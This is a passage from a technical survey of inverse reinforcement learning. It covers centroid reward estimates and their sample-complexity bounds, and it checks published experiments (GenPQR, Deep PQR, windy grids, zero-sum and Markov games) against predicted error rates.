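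The feasible set is unbounded, so the average depends on which part of it the learner includes. If the learner includes all feasible rewards with entries between −1 and 1, the volume of included rewards is larger for some policies than for others. The paper therefore bounds the soft value function V and the advantages Q − V instead of the rewards. For a given policy π, the included rewards are λ log π + V − γPV for all V with entries between −C and C. This set has the same shape and volume for every policy, provided the bound on the advantages is loose enough.

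The average of V over a symmetric box is zero, so the centroid is λ log π, the same compatible reward that earlier sections obtained by setting V = 0. Its sample complexity follows from estimating log-probabilities. To estimate log π to within ε for every state and action with probability at least 1 − δ, Theorem 5.2 requires

16 log²(4|S||A|/δ) / (ε²αp)

trajectories, where α is a lower bound on the action probabilities that the learner sets in advance and p is the smallest probability that a trajectory visits any given state. The dependence on α and ε matches the exponential worst case in the section on lower bounds.

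The agent plans in the new environment without the entropy bonus, so that it doesn't just repeat the old policy. It then looks for the path along which the expert's action probabilities are highest. In the original environment, the resulting policy is also optimal for the true reward without the bonus. The estimator assigns the lowest possible reward to every action in states missing from the data, so the agent tends to avoid those states.

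The centroid is not guaranteed to agree with the true reward in a new environment. If the learner in Example 3.3 sees only the first expert, who chooses uniformly, the centroid is the same for all states and actions. In the third environment, the agent is then indifferent between staying in state 0 and leaving. This indifference is reasonable because the data fit the true reward and its negative equally well, but it leaves the agent's behavior to chance.

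The centroid can also be systematically wrong, because it favors states in which the expert had a clear preference. Suppose that in the original environment actions don't affect the next state. In state X both actions have a reward of 1, so the expert chooses each half the time. In state Y one action has a reward of 0 and the other −5, so at λ = 1 the expert takes the first 99.3% of the time. The centroid assigns −0.69 per step in X and −0.007 per step to the better action in Y. If the new dynamics let an agent choose a state and stay there, an agent optimizing the centroid chooses Y and loses 1 in true reward at every step.

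## Numerical tests of the bounds

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the reward, computes the soft-optimal policy and draws demonstrations from it. Because the true reward is known, the researcher can check whether the estimation error falls as fast as the theory predicts. On a plot of log error against log sample size, an error of order 1/√n has slope −0.5 and a squared error of order 1/n has slope −1. Two of the published experiments below include enough numbers to compute a slope for the reward error, and in both the slope is much flatter than predicted.

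### GenPQR against Deep PQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods in an environment adapted from the Deep PQR paper. States are five-dimensional, there are five actions, γ is 0.9, λ is 1, and each trajectory lasts 10 steps. One action is an anchor with zero reward, and lowering its score in the expert's softmax makes it rarer. Both methods start from the same policy estimate, which comes from AIRL, an adversarial method that trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's.

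The mean squared errors in the reward, with 95% intervals over 100 runs, are:

| Trajectories | Anchor's share of choices | Deep PQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 ± 0.15 | 0.91 ± 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| 1,000 | about 25% | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.06 |

GenPQR has a large advantage when anchor observations are scarce but almost none in the last row, where each method's reward has a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward.

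The last two rows differ only in the amount of data. GenPQR's squared error drops from 0.63 to 0.60, a log-log slope of about −0.05, whereas a 1/n rate would bring it down to 0.25. The policy estimate is probably the main reason. With 1,000 trajectories, replacing AIRL with behavior cloning lowers GenPQR's error from 0.63 to 0.37. Behavior cloning also predicts held-out actions better, by 0.062 in average log-likelihood, so the AIRL policy has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 0.062 from the expert's. The theorem's 1/√n rate requires the policy estimate's error to vanish with more data, which may not hold for AIRL.

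These figures also show how loose the bound is. A divergence of 0.062 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 in the log-probabilities. For an anchor with a 25% share, GenPQR's theorem multiplies that error by at least 38, so its bound on the reward error is at least 13. The observed reward error is √0.63, or about 0.79.

A further comparison, again with 1,000 trajectories, uses the same AIRL policy to produce four different rewards:

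| Reward | Mean squared error | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Deep PQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AIRL's own reward network, which ignores the action | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Logarithm of the policy | 3.40 | 0.37 |

All four rewards have the same held-out likelihood because they share a policy, so we can't tell a good reward from a bad one by how well it predicts the expert's choices in the old environment. The large error in the last row arises mostly because the log-policy doesn't satisfy the anchor normalization used for scoring, not because of estimation error.

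With 2,500 trajectories, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 cuts the anchor observations from about 6,400 to 800. Deep PQR's squared error rises above 4, while GenPQR's stays below 0.5. The factor √C₁ in GenPQR's bound grows from at least 2 to at least 5.6 over this range, but its error in the experiment does not grow comparably. Sharing information across actions evidently helps more than the bound implies.

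The last experiment replaces the anchor with the average reward in each state, which the learner estimates from a separate sample of states and outcomes. There are 20 actions and 2,500 behavior trajectories:

| Method | Outcome trajectories | Mean squared reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep PQR | none | 2.253 |
| GenPQR with the anchor | none | 0.443 |
| GenPQR with outcomes | 100 | 0.452 |
| GenPQR with outcomes | 500 | 0.259 |
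| GenPQR with outcomes | 5,000 | 0.210 |
| GenPQR with the exact policy and average rewards | not needed | 0.097 |

With 5,000 outcome trajectories, GenPQR beats its anchor version in all 100 runs, but it uses noisy observations of the reward that the other two methods don't. Doubling the outcome sample from 2,500 to 5,000 lowers the error only from 0.217 to 0.210, so most of the remaining error must come from elsewhere. Nearly half of the remaining error would persist even with the exact policy and average rewards, because the learner still has to estimate Q, which it does with eight rounds of fitted Q-evaluation. At γ = 0.9, the starting guess can still have 43% of its original influence after eight rounds, although any part that is equal for all actions cancels when the learner computes the reward.

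### Transfer between windy grids

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) test their theorem on learning from two experts in an experiment. The agent moves on a 6 × 6 grid with four actions, and the wind pushes it one cell further with probability β. One expert faces a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Stronger wind makes the two environments more different and increases their second principal angle.

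The experiment uses ten random rewards, each equal to +1 or −1 at 10 state-action pairs and zero elsewhere. For each reward, both experts provide between 1,000 and a million trajectories of 100 steps at λ = 0.3. The learner then applies its reward in two new environments. One has a south wind at full strength, and the other has no wind but rotates the actions, so that "right" moves the agent down.

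More demonstrations and stronger wind bring the recovered reward closer to the true one, measured by Euclidean distance after removing constants. A larger principal angle also reduces the loss in both new environments, as the theorem predicts, especially in the one with rotated actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour plot medians over the ten runs but don't tabulate them, so readers can't compute a slope from reported numbers. The experiments compare wind strengths and don't include competing methods.

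They also conclude that the method needs many demonstrations. The largest data sets contain 100 million choices from each expert, for a reward with only 144 entries. They attribute this need to overfitting, because the learner tries to match visit frequencies that contain sampling error.

When the wind is weak, the recovered reward depends heavily on the algorithm's starting reward. In the limiting case, the two experts would have identical 36-dimensional shaping spaces. Once constants are removed, the experts' behavior would contain no information about the reward along the remaining 35 directions. The algorithm starts from 144 independent standard normal numbers, so it would keep its random starting values along those directions. Even with perfect data, the recovered reward would typically be about 6.1 away from the true reward, which has length 3.2. Starting from zero would reduce this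 distance to about 1.6. Much of the reward error at low wind may therefore come from the random start.

With finite data, sampling error in the visit frequencies also pushes the reward along the same directions, where the min-max loss has no curvature to limit the drift. Villin and colleagues' projection step would prevent it.

### Zero-sum games

Liao and colleagues simulate matrix games at λ = 2, with 1,000 to a million observed plays and 100 repetitions for each sample size. In their first game, one player has four actions and the other has six, and the equilibrium determines both unknown payoff weights. The plotted errors in the weights and the payoff matrix fall at close to the predicted 1/√N rate.

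The second game has six actions per player and six weights, and the equilibrium doesn't fully determine the weights. The algorithm returns one member of its confidence set. As expected, the returned weights don't converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium they imply converges to the true equilibrium. The theorem for this case bounds the Hausdorff distance between the confidence set and the feasible set. The experiment doesn't measure that distance, so it doesn't test the predicted rate.

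Their Markov game has four states, five actions per player, six steps and two reward weights:

| Sample size | Reward error | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 ± 0.16 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 ± 0.10 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 ± 0.07 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 ± 0.05 | 0.0024 |

The reward error is the Euclidean distance over all entries. The equilibrium error is the sum of the two players' total variation distances from their true strategies. Over the whole range, the equilibrium error has a slope of −0.47, close to the expected −0.5, but the reward error has a slope of only −0.23. The reward error's slope also flattens, from −0.37 between the first two rows to −0.12 between the last two.

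This pattern suggests that part of the reward error doesn't shrink. A constant error of about 1.3, added in quadrature to a sampling error of order 1/√N, reproduces all four values to within their intervals. One possible source is the transition model, which assumes that transition probabilities are linear in the same two features as the reward. If the simulated transitions aren't linear in those features, the predicted future values stay wrong however much data the learner has. The equilibrium also may not determine the reward uniquely, in which case the theorem, which again concerns sets, could still hold. Liao and colleagues read the table as evidence that their method is consistent, which the equilibrium errors support but the reward errors don't yet.

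Virk and colleagues, who also estimate the temperature, plot the errors in the weights and in λ for matrix games. Both errors follow the predicted 1/√N line. The group then tests what happens if the learner assumes the wrong length for the weight vector, using a game with 20 actions per player, an eight-entry weight vector of length 5 and a temperature of 2. The error in the vector's direction stays low as the assumed length ranges from a tenth of the true length to ten times it.

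That result was guaranteed, because the assumed length only rescales the estimated weights and temperature by the same factor. A learner that assumes a length of 50 would report a temperature of about 20 and the same direction.

### Rare actions, low temperatures and long horizons

These experiments hardly test the most pessimistic bounds, which concern experts that almost never take some actions. The GenPQR experiments come closest by making the anchor rarer, but even with 40 actions the expert still chooses it about 3% of the time. In the 20-action experiment, GenPQR with the anchor has a reward error of 0.443 when errors are weighted by the expert's choices and 0.454 when all actions are weighted equally. This small difference also suggests that few actions were extremely rare, because it would usually be much larger if the expert almost never took some of them.

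The GenPQR experiments also clip estimated probabilities to the range 0.01 to 0.99. In the two-action example at λ = 1, this limits the estimated gap to 4.6, so a true gap of 10 would produce an error of at least 5.4 regardless of the number of demonstrations.

The windy grid has the lowest temperature, λ = 0.3. If two actions there have the same future but rewards of 1 and −1, the expert chooses the better one about 790 times as often. Such lopsided choices may account for some of the million-trajectory requirement, but the experiment can't test this because it never varies the temperature. In the games of Liao and colleagues, λ is 2, so a payoff advantage of 1 makes an action only 1.6 times as likely.

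The horizon doesn't vary within an experiment either. GenPQR is always run with γ = 0.9, and the Markov game always lasts six steps. These experiments therefore don't test the predicted exponential growth in R/(λ(1−γ)). The earlier example with actions b, a and a′ would be an easy way to test it, since its lower bound already rises steeply between λ = 10 and λ = 1.

### Simulated experts and people

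The experts in all of these simulations are soft-optimal by construction, unlike the demonstrators in Kim and colleagues' portal experiment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory allows for imperfect experts by adding a term to the loss that more demonstrations can't reduce, but their simulations don't test this case.

Even checking the model is difficult when the demonstrators are people. Every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward, so behavior in a single environment can't refute the model unless the learner restricts the reward. Suppose a person picks the better of two actions 90% of the time, whether the true reward gap is 1 or 10, because the mistakes come from lapses of attention. At λ = 1, the learner infers a gap of 2.2 in both cases. More demonstrations narrow the confidence interval around 2.2, and the fitted policy matches how often the person picks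 each action.

The simulations above can't show how common such behavior is. The doctor-visit and sterilization data come from real decisions, but nobody knows the true rewards, and the predictions concern restrictions that those people didn't face. A quantitative test on people would require fitting the reward in one environment, changing the dynamics in a known way, and comparing the predicted choices with people's actual choices. It would also require fixing a normalization in advance, because otherwise the learner could choose whichever compatible reward fit the new choices.
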